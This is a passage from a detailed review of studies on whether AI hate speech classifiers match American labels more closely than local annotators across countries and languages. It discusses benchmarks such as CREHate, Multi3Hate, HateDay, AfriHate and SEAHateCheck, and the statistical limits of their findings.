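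3. GPT-4's correlation of 0.41 with English-speaking volunteers would fall to about 0.27.

So if a zone's volunteers held exactly the same views as English speakers but gave only one rating per text, the zone would score about 0.27. The African-Islamic zone scored 0.25, which is almost what one would expect without any cultural difference. In several zones alpha was only 0.20–0.24, which lowers the expected score to about 0.2.

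The same applies to social acceptability. Alpha for those ratings was 0.20 in the African-Islamic zone, so the calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.34 even if GPT-4 doesn't lean towards English speakers. The measured correlation was 0.47. Low agreement within a zone can reflect real differences between its countries, but that wouldn't show that GPT-4 favours the West. For hate speech, only the English-speaking zone's correlation passed the study's strict significance threshold, partly because of the number of ratings.

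The website may also have influenced the answers, because after each rating it showed volunteers how an AI system and other participants from the same country had responded. Volunteers may have adjusted their later ratings to match. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that people choose whether to take part and that small groups may not represent the populations they come from.

### The lack of reruns on newer models

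Later papers often cite the 2023 findings as if they described language models in general. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful memes, credits CREHate with revealing "a systematic alignment" between model predictions and American cultural norms. That fits GPT-4's highest score but not those of GPT-3.5, Orca 2 or Flan-T5.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It adds components meant to represent cultural concepts and communication styles to Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trains the resulting system for several tasks, including hate speech detection. On CREHate, the system scored 85.29% on American labels and 81.38% on Singaporean ones, a gap of 3.9 points. On unanimous posts, the gap was 2.6 points (95.31% and 92.76%).

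The gaps are smaller than GPT-4's, but the countries come in the same order: the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Australia and Singapore. The system is built on a Chinese model, so the matching order is a further hint that the labels themselves contribute to it. However, Shen and colleagues trained their system for the task, so we can't tell from its scores how an ordinary Qwen3 would label the posts. They compare it with the 2023 scores for GPT-4 and the other original models, not with current general-purpose models.

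*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested how assigning a personality to a model affects its hate speech labels. It used only the 365 CREHate posts labeled hateful in all five countries, so a model's accuracy is the same whichever country's labels it is compared with.

Two studies reused the NLPositionality hate speech data with models from 2024, but compared groups by gender and ethnicity instead of country. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on this and four other datasets. In the NLPositionality data, GPT-4o mini's judgments had a correlation of 0.66 with those of White annotators, 0.65 with Asian, 0.59 with Hispanic and 0.41 with Black annotators. Lower agreement with Black than with White annotators was the only ethnic gap that appeared in every dataset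 that allowed the comparison. Gender and ethnicity together explained very little of whether a model agreed with an individual annotator. They explained much more when combined with the difficulty of the text, the annotator's strictness and agreement within the annotator's group.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, also found small effects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with three prompts each. In the NLPositionality data, the models agreed slightly less with white and college-educated annotators than with others, contrary to earlier findings. In a second dataset, on offensiveness, they agreed slightly more with white annotators. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would match any one of them.

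The result on race is hard to interpret because the website asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity. Brown and colleagues count 766 "non-white" annotators and 296 white ones, so their non-white group probably includes many people abroad who were never asked. Neither study compares American annotators with annotators from other countries, so weak effects of race or gender don't rule out the possibility that models match some countries' annotators better than others.

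It is therefore unknown whether the models that companies use in 2026 still match American labels better than Singaporean ones. Finding out would be fairly easy, because the public *CREHate* repository contains the raw annotations for all 1,580 posts and the code for running the prompts, including those that name a country.

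## Does the match with American labels persist in other languages?

Models from 2024 tended to match American labels best even when the content was in German, Spanish, Hindi or Mandarin, though by a smaller margin in Hindi. This evidence comes mainly from one study of 300 memes. More recent studies test only whether a model gives the same verdict on the same text in two languages. The strongest recent models usually do, but their verdicts can still differ from those of local annotators.

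### 300 memes in five languages

CREHate contains only English posts. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) extended the comparison to other languages with parallel content. It used memes from a website where users add their own short captions to popular images. The dataset covers 45 images on 15 topics, such as Islam, Mexico, feminism and the police.

The researchers kept only English captions that needed the image to make sense and that didn't rely on wordplay, which is hard to translate. They used Google Translate to translate the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations in two rounds.

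The 445 annotators came from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. All were native speakers who had spent most of their lives in their country and identified only with its culture. The researchers also required them to live there, but relaxed this rule for India and China when they could find no more participants. Everyone read the UN definition of hate speech and labelled the memes in their own language. Each meme received at least five votes per country, and more if the vote was tied.

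### Disagreement by topic

On average, two countries' labels match on 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agree most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). All five countries' labels match on 44%.

As with CREHate, much of this disagreement would arise without any national differences. When Bui and colleagues formed panels by randomly mixing annotators from all five countries, two panels agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Agreement between pairs of countries was five points lower on average, compared with about two points lower in CREHate. The larger gap is plausible because these countries are less alike and the annotators didn't have to read English.

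| Category | Average agreement | US and Germany (highest) | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78% | 83% | US and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 77% | 81% | US and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 75% | 77% | US and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 69% | 72% | US and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 61% | 73% | US and China, 42% |

American and Chinese annotators gave opposite labels to more than half of the LGBTQ+ memes. However, that category covers a single topic, transgender people, and only three of the 45 images, so it probably contains about 20 memes.

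Local events explain some of the disagreement. One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German label is "hate", probably because German annotators remember New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, after which about 1,200 people filed criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. What happened that night set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy, but annotators elsewhere may never have heard of it.

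To find out why American and Indian labels differ so often, Bui and colleagues showed the disputed memes to seven speakers of Hindi and English, each born in one country and living in the other. Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms together made up 53.6% of the reasons they gave. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Ambiguity accounted for 10.3% and translation errors for 5.2%.

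Bui and colleagues probably overstate the role of culture when they conclude that it explains most of the disagreement. The seven readers knew that the two countries had disagreed and had to explain why, which encourages cultural explanations. The American and Indian labels differ on 33% of the memes, but two randomly mixed panels also differ on 21%, so many of the disputed memes would probably have divided any two panels. The low figure for translation errors suggests that the countries were mostly judging the same content.

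### The models' lean towards US labels

Bui and colleagues tested five models that accept images: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the open models Qwen2-VL, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2. Each model labelled the memes in all five languages, both from the image alone and with the caption also typed into the prompt, which gives 50 combinations of model, language and input. The instructions were in English, and each result is an average over six versions of the prompt.

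Accuracy was highest on US labels in 42 of the 50 configurations. The table shows GPT-4o's percent accuracy when it received only the image.

| Language of the memes | US labels | German labels | Mexican labels | Indian labels | Chinese labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| German | 73.8 | 71.6 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Spanish | 74.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
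| Hindi | 69.7 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Mandarin | 71.3 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 63.0 | 68.1 |

GPT-4o's judgments of the Hindi memes matched the American labels more often than the Indian ones, even though the Indian annotators had labelled the Hindi memes and the American annotators had seen only the English versions.

The gap shrank from 12.7 points on English memes to 4.3 points on Hindi ones, mainly because GPT-4o's accuracy on US labels fell. Trouble reading Hindi script in an image was probably part of the reason. With the caption typed out, the gap on Hindi memes was 7.4 points.

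These gaps have wide margins of error because there are only 300 memes. The 12.7-point gap has a margin of about six points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of memes. The 7.4-point gap only just exceeds its margin, and the 4.3-point gap is within its margin. GPT-4o's 3.6-point gap between US and German labels on English memes could also be due to chance. The study's significance tests don't settle whether the choice of memes explains these gaps, because they compare results across the six prompts, not across memes. The 42 configurations all use the same memes and labels, so they don't independently confirm the gaps.

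When American and Indian annotators labelled an English meme differently, GPT-4o must have matched the American label about 69% of the time. This pattern may not be specifically American. German labels match American ones on 78% of the memes overall and Indian ones on about 69%, so a model that judged like the German panel would also agree more with the American labels than the Indian ones, by about nine points.

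Noisy labels alone do not explain GPT-4o's low accuracy for India. Indian and Mexican annotators agreed among themselves to about the same degree (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 and 0.39), yet the model's accuracy on English memes was six points higher for Mexico. Its 63.1% accuracy for India is only slightly better than the 60% it would get by always answering "hate".

Qwen2-VL was built in China, but it matched US labels best in all ten of its configurations. Even on Mandarin memes, its accuracy was 66.1% for US labels and 60.6% for Chinese ones. On English memes, the gap was more than twice as large (71.5% and 58.9%).

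The eight exceptions came from Gemini 1.5 Pro (five) and LLaVA OneVision (three). In six, the model best matched Mexican labels, including five on memes in Hindi or Mandarin. A model best matched the country whose language it was reading in only two of the eight (Gemini with German memes and LLaVA with Spanish ones). The exceptions therefore provide little evidence that changing the language brings a model closer to the local view.

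Larger models leaned more towards US labels than smaller ones did. Bui and colleagues compared models with more than 70 billion parameters to models from the same families with fewer than 10 billion. The larger models were about 5.5 points more accurate on US labels but only about one point more accurate on Indian and Chinese labels. These averages vary considerably, but they fit the CREHate results, where GPT-4 was the most accurate model and also had the largest gap between countries.

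The source of the memes may exaggerate the lean towards American labels. The topics include Mexico, India and China, but the captions come from English-speaking users of one website. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* criticises the dataset for this, arguing that translated English memes miss the humour and symbols of other communities. On CREHate, GPT-4's lean was larger on posts from mainly American sources than on local posts, and the same could be true of memes. No one appears to have repeated the five-country comparison with a 2026 model.

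### Prompts in the local language

The instructions in these tests were in English, which might have pushed the models towards American judgments. Bui and colleagues therefore tried native-language prompting with GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. They separately tested country prompting, which tells the model which country's standards to apply. The table shows how many points each method added to accuracy on the matching country's labels, with the caption typed out in every case.

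| Memes and labels | GPT-4o, native-language prompt | GPT-4o, country named | Qwen2-VL, native-language prompt | Qwen2-VL, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Spanish, Mexico | −0.2 | −2.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Hindi, India | +1.0 | −2.7 | +5.1 | 0.0 |
| Mandarin, China | +0.7 | −1.4 | +1.7 | −2.7 |

None of the changes in the table is statistically significant. The largest gain was Qwen2-VL's 5.1 points with Hindi instructions, which seem to have helped the model with the task in general rather than shifted it towards Indian judgments. Its accuracy on Hindi memes also rose by 3.7 points for US labels and by 5.3 to 6.5 points for German, Mexican and Chinese ones. With native-language prompts, both models still matched US labels best in all four languages.

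Naming the country lowered accuracy in seven of the eight cases and didn't improve it in the other. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on CREHate, so the failure isn't limited to English text.

Results from newer models don't clearly change the earlier findings on native-language prompting. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* tested such prompts on memes from six language communities, including Arabic, Bengali and Italian. With native-language prompts and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose slightly, from 0.663 to 0.671, but GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.621 to 0.553 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.574 to 0.549. The paper recommends native-language prompting, but these scores don't support that as a general rule.

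The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the content. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested models' moral judgments in English and Chinese, varying the scenario's language and the reasoning language separately. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts about twice as much as changing the scenario's language. In the meme tests, the models only had to choose between two answers, so those results don't show how reasoning in Hindi first would affect their verdicts on Hindi memes. Even if it changed the verdicts, they wouldn't necessarily move closer to Indian labels.

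### Subtle harms in 28 languages

Five languages are a small sample, but *RTP-LX* (De Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) covers 28, with about 1,100 toxic prompts in each. The dataset shows which kinds of harm models miss, but it can't show whether models agree more with Americans than with other people, because only speakers of each language labelled its prompts.

Most of the prompts are the beginnings of toxic English sentences from Reddit. Professional translators adapted them rather than translating them literally, replacing American references with local ones where they could. For most languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts tied to the local culture, hard to translate into English and free of swearing. One Thai prompt is a question about the role of a monarch in a country. It sounds harmless, but some answers could offend Thai readers because criticising the royal family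 is taboo and can be illegal.

Three professional annotators per language scored each prompt for overall toxicity and seven specific harms. For most harms, the scale ran from 1 (absent) to 3 (explicit). Annotators in every language also received the same set of values to use when in doubt, which may have made the labels more alike across languages.

De Wynter and colleagues tested ten models in May 2024. To measure agreement, they used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts a difference between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2. The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at 0.22 below that average, and Gemma 2B was furthest, at 0.54 below.

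The models agreed fairly well with people on violence, sexual content and insults, but poorly on microaggressions (such as "where are you really from?"), bias and identity attacks. They also tended to score a harm as either absent or explicit, rather than use the middle score, which fits remarks that are harmful only in context. As a result, they often missed such remarks or exaggerated them.

Raw agreement hides this problem. Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, had the highest raw agreement of the ten models but nearly the lowest kappa. De Wynter and colleagues suspect that it mostly gave the same answer regardless of the prompt.

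Agreement was also up to about 10% lower in languages with little online text than in those with plenty. This could reflect weaker command of the language, less knowledge of the culture or both.

More recent models also differ from people on some subtle harms. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write stories in ten languages. The researchers looked for pairs of traits that the models linked unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. The same models and 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated how harmful each link was.

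The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62. The models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overrated the harm of gender stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training. All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, so the models' difficulty with subtle harms also extends to audiences in English-speaking countries.

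In a joint exercise, AI safety institutes and other public bodies reached a similar conclusion about judging chatbot replies, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They put translated prompts in ten languages to two open models, used a third model to judge the replies, and had people check its verdicts. They found the judge promising as a baseline but still wanted human review, especially for subtle harms and mixed signals. For example, some replies in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

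### One model's verdicts in different languages

If a model labels a post "hate" in English but "not hate" in Urdu, Urdu-speaking users get less protection than English-speaking users under the same rules. Researchers can test for such differences without local annotators by giving a model the same content in several languages and comparing its labels.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave the same verdicts across 25 languages. The models judged whether answers, summaries, translations and dialogue replies, all taken from the reference solutions, were correct or good, not whether they were harmful. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa averaged only about 0.3, and agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher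 for European languages than for languages such as Telugu.

A kappa of 0.3 sounds worse than it is. When a judge approves almost everything, its verdicts in two languages will usually match by chance, so kappa can be low even if they rarely differ. Two of the results illustrate this:

1. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers in one question-answering test. At that rate, two verdicts on the same answer would match about 95.4% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 means that they actually matched about 96.1% of the time.
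2. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54, when it judged summaries. But it approved only 65.6% of them, so chance agreement was about 55%, and its verdicts in two languages matched only about 79% of the time.

A follow-up, *When Languages Disagree* (2026), found that one judge's kappa ranged from about 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets, again on tasks unrelated to harm.

Some newer models are much more consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Consistency across languages therefore varies greatly between models, although this study tested political questions rather than harm labels.

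The best recent evidence on hate speech concerns Urdu. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations.

| Model | Label changed in English | Flagged only in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
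| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The last column counts posts that a model labelled normal in the original language but hateful or offensive in English. These counts are much smaller than those in the first column because most changes were either between "hateful" and "offensive" or from one of those labels to normal. Fewer labels changed for Urdu in Latin script, which is common on social media, than for Urdu in the traditional script, though only one dataset allowed a direct comparison.

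Some of these changes come from the translations. In a check on 125 posts with three of the models, labels changed for 12–15% of posts with Google Translate and 19–25% with a weaker translation system. Kara-Isitt and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its label when given the same Urdu post twice, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with language.

A smaller check of GPT-4o found a difference in the same direction for two African languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared the model's harm labels for chatbot replies before and after translation into English. After correction for multiple tests, significant shifts remained only for Igbo and Swahili, and for both, GPT-4o labelled more replies harmful in English.

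A model that applied American judgments in every language would be consistent across languages but could still disagree with local annotators. In the Urdu study, all five models, given the posts in the original, labelled as normal 1,216 that the datasets' annotators had labelled hateful. Kara-Isitt and colleagues haven't reviewed these posts and suspect that some of the human labels are biased, so the number isn't a count of model errors. It does show that models can agree with each other and still differ from the people who labelled the data.

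Some newer moderation models may learn this kind of consistency in training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the multilingual data for PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119, relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. If developers keep the original labels, the translated data will reflect the judgments of English-speaking annotators. The Cologne meme would then enter the German training data as "not hate", although German annotators labelled it "hate".

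## What do models get wrong in posts written by local users?

In posts by local users, models miss hate that depends on local slang or references, and they flag harmless expressions that would alarm an outsider. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 recognise far more local slang than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But the broadest test on a random sample of real posts used small models from 2024, so it is unclear how well current models would handle a typical mix of posts.

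### Where the labelled posts come from

Developers train and test hate speech classifiers on public datasets of labelled posts. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 of these datasets in eight languages. Twenty-nine were in English, 12 in Arabic, seven each in Spanish and German, and only three in Indonesian. The English share of the datasets fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023.

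An English dataset can leave out most of the world's English speakers. For English, Arabic and Spanish, the team estimated where users lived from location tags and the locations in their Twitter profiles. Most of the users who wrote the English posts lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish posts, and Jordan dominated the Arabic ones. Fewer English posts came from India, Nigeria and Pakistan than their numbers of English speakers would suggest. The same was true of Egypt, Algeria and Iraq for Arabic, and of Colombia, Venezuela and Peru for Spanish.

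The English skew largely reflects Twitter's user base, as a country's share of the datasets correlates at 0.99 with its share of Twitter's English-speaking users. The correlation is much lower for Spanish (0.43) and Arabic (0.21), where researchers often chose to study a particular country. Jordan leads in Arabic, for example, mainly because one large dataset focused on Jordanian users.

The English result is based on limited data, because the team could locate the users who wrote only 8% of the English posts, compared with 52% of the Arabic posts and 27% of the Spanish ones.

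Even less is known about who labelled the English posts. None of the English datasets that Tonneau and colleagues checked reported the origin of both the posts and the annotators. About two thirds of the Arabic and Spanish datasets reported both, and the two at least partly matched. In one collection of English tweets, 48% of the crowd workers came from Venezuela. So even if the English posts are mostly American, the people who labelled them are not always American.

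### A random day on Twitter

Public datasets also contain much more hate than an ordinary feed, because researchers usually search for it with keywords. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic test, *HateDay*, from random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English.

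Three annotators per sample labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They all followed the same detailed rules, so the results mostly show whether models recognise hate in local posts and are weaker evidence of differences in local norms. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The researchers measured performance with average precision. The model ranks all the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. For each hateful tweet, precision is the share of tweets up to that point in the ranking that are hateful, and the measure averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about the share of hateful tweets in the dataset, which is less than 2% here.

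The table compares two small language models with the best openly available classifier for each sample and with Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments. All figures are average precision in percent.

| Sample | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B | Best open classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 7.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
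| German | 5.8 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| United States | 4.9 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| India | 13.4 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 2.6 | 1.6 | 30.9 | 8.6 |
| Kenya | 1.5 | 0.8 | none found | 9.1 |

Average precision across all systems and samples was 9.4%, compared with 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short invented sentences. Some of this drop is unavoidable because average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the model is equally good at telling them from other posts.

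Tonneau and colleagues emphasise that the best system's score for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages but only 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. However, the best score for English was about the same as for Arabic, and the best score for India was more than three times the best score for the United States, so these averages don't show that models do best on English or American posts.

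India's lead over Kenya mostly disappears after a rough correction for how common hate is. Both countries' best scores are about 25 times the score of a random ranking. Kenya's score is very uncertain because the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

Both language models did worse than Perspective in all 12 samples. But each has only eight billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how the much larger models that companies use in 2026 would do.

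Even the best systems in the test would need a lot of human help. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets that the best system ranked as most hateful, they would find only 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets.

### Fifteen African languages

GPT-4o's accuracy varies widely across African languages. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages and trained native speakers to label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. The table gives GPT-4o's macro-F1 over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 100, with zero and 20 labelled examples in the prompt. Annotator agreement is measured with a version of kappa.

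| Language | Annotator agreement | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 0.68 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.68 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 73.7 | 84.6 |
| Igbo | 0.80 | 68.8 | 80.8 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.61 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 62.5 | 74.9 |
| Amharic | 0.63 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
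| Oromo | 0.63 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Xhosa | 0.62 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| Zulu | 0.81 | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| Twi | 0.75 | 52.7 | 75.9 |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 45.8 | 59.6 |

Noisy labels don't explain the pattern. Zulu annotators agreed with each other more than Swahili annotators did, but GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 19 points lower in Zulu than in Swahili.

Differences in how the team found the tweets probably explain some of it. For Twi, native speakers hand-picked tweets using hateful keywords and the accounts of people known for abusive posts. As a result, fewer than 5% of the Twi tweets are neutral, compared with about 45% of the Swahili ones, so a handful of mistakes on neutral tweets can lower the Twi macro-F1 a lot.

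Some of the lowest scores don't seem to come from not knowing the language either. With five labelled examples, GPT-4o's score in Twi rose from 52.7 to 73.2, and Llama 3.1 70B's average across all the languages rose from 37.2 to 55.4. Five examples are too few for a model to learn Twi, but it can learn from them where these annotators draw the line between "abusive" and "hateful". In Hausa, even 20 examples barely helped GPT-4o, and its F1 for the "hateful" label alone was about 41, compared with 75 in Igbo. Misunderstood words or references are a more plausible explanation there.

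### Tests from Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore is useful for studying local language because people there mix English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil, often in the same sentence. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapts HateCheck's sentences to Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Local experts chose the targeted groups, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. Each sentence tests a specific skill, such as recognising a threat or a negated insult, but none is a real post.

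The team trained five small or older models on existing hate speech datasets. Models trained only on English data caught an average of 11% of the hateful sentences overall and under 1% of those in Tamil. Adding Mandarin and Malay data raised the overall average to 41%, but the models still caught only 6% of the hateful sentences in Tamil.

By 2026, the best model handled Tamil far better. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested larger models without extra training. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 86 in Tamil, its third-best result in eight languages. Its scores ranged from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian.

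The choice of model affected scores more than the language did. DeepSeek scored 68 in Tamil, 18 points below o3, while o3's scores in its best and worst languages differed by nine points.

Another Singaporean test, *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), used material closer to everyday speech. Its dataset, RabakBench, has 1,341 Singlish texts. Some are comments from local forums, some are forum comments rewritten as requests to a chatbot, and about a fifth are texts that language models wrote to fool moderation systems. The team translated all of them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and tested 13 moderation systems.

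WildGuard, an open model built for English, had an F1 of 79 in Singlish, 69 in Chinese, 39 in Malay and only 2 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard, which had the best average, scored between 79 and 84 in all four.

These scores are good evidence that some systems can't read Tamil, but they do little to show that the better ones judge as Singaporeans would. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of 87, higher than Qwen3Guard's average of 82. Also, the labels come from a vote among three language models. Those models agreed well with six Singlish-speaking experts (an average kappa of 0.70), but the comparison covered only 50 texts.

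### Local hate that models miss

The clearest recent evidence that models miss hate comes from Chinese internet slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 974 terms that look innocent but have acquired a harmful meaning. For example, "Android" can be an insult for people seen as poor or low-class, in contrast to owners of Apple phones, and "country girl" can be a derogatory label for feminists.

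The team tested moderation services and language models on 490 harmful sentences containing such terms and 134 sentences with harmless new slang. For comparison, they used 368 sentences without new slang, some openly hateful and some safe.

| System | Harmful slang caught | Accuracy on sentences without new slang |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation service | 0% | 55.4% |
| Perspective | 5.9% | 73.9% |
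| Tencent moderation service | 16.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o was as good as the newer models at ordinary sentences but missed almost half of the harmful slang. It made almost no mistakes on the harmless slang. Gemini 3 Flash caught most of the harmful slang and still correctly left about 97% of the harmless sentences unflagged. Baidu's service flagged nothing in either test, though a local company developed it.

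The slang is real, but Qwen3-Max wrote the example sentences and helped classify the terms as harmful or not, which may have raised its score. The researchers and their colleagues then checked the results. They counted a meaning as established if it appeared on the first page of search results, so the labels reflect documented usage more than a panel's reaction. The list also includes euphemisms for sex, which a model might interpret correctly and still rate as acceptable.

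A literal translation can hide an insult. One Korean comment mocks excessive patriotism with a word that combines "nation" and "methamphetamine". The English translation, "extreme national pride", sounds much milder. In an example from *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of moderation across cultures, a language model received an explanation of the term and labelled the comment offensive, matching the human label.

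Models also miss more hate against some groups than others. In Ng and colleagues' 2026 Southeast Asian tests, models without extra training generally scored 70 to 78 on model-written sentences about religion and ethnicity, but often below 60 on those about disabled people and people living with HIV.

Models make a similar mistake with Hindi comments about disability. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) translated derogatory comments about disabled people from English into Hindi. Western language models rated the Hindi versions as less harmful than the English originals and sometimes interpreted them as positive. Disabled Indian raters considered the comments about equally harmful in both languages.

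Caste is harder to assess because researchers have had little data. In *HateDay*, caste hate appeared only in India. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian-language resources, lists a 2025 dataset as the first curated collection of caste hate in Hindi. Earlier Hindi evaluations therefore probably show little about how often models miss caste insults.

Models miss some hateful posts because their definition of hate differs from the annotators'. In the German sample of *HateDay*, 66% of hateful tweets targeted politics, the highest share of any sample, and one example calls the Greens "vermin". In ten of the 12 samples, political hate made up a larger share of the hateful tweets that models missed than of all hateful tweets. A model that counts only attacks on traits such as religion or ethnicity as hate would not flag the tweet about the Greens, even if it interpreted every word correctly.

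### Harmless speech that models flag

Singaporeans sometimes say "jump down MRT track", referring to the city's metro, to express frustration. Human annotators recognised the phrase as a common exaggeration, but Chua and colleagues report that most of the moderation systems flagged it as serious self-harm. This mistake may do little damage if a chatbot responds by offering help, but it can also lead a platform to remove an ordinary complaint.

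Models mistake swearing for hate in many places. In the *HateDay* samples, offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best system in each sample ranked as most hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered the truly hateful tweets among those 50. Models therefore make this mistake even in the United States, which supplies much of their training data.

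Models often flag sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. In the 2024 Singaporean tests, the two best-performing models, Mistral and SeaLLM, correctly classified at most 22% of these sentences as not hateful. Ng and colleagues found in 2026 that such sentences were still among the hardest for models without extra training, across all the Southeast Asian languages they tested. These errors can penalise members of a targeted group who repeat an insult to object to it.

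The same word can be harmless in one place and insulting in another. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Muhammad and colleagues found that most of the Hausa tweets they first collected using hateful keywords were neutral, partly because of such words. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, and a short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. These differences in meaning show why a system that relies on keywords would flag harmless posts, though they are not documented model errors.

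Language models may also flag too many Korean political comments as offensive. Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, collected 9.28 million comments on South Korean political news from 2024. They labelled the comments with three language models known for good Korean and with classifiers trained on older human labels. The language models marked about 80% of the comments as offensive, while the classifiers marked 55–63%.

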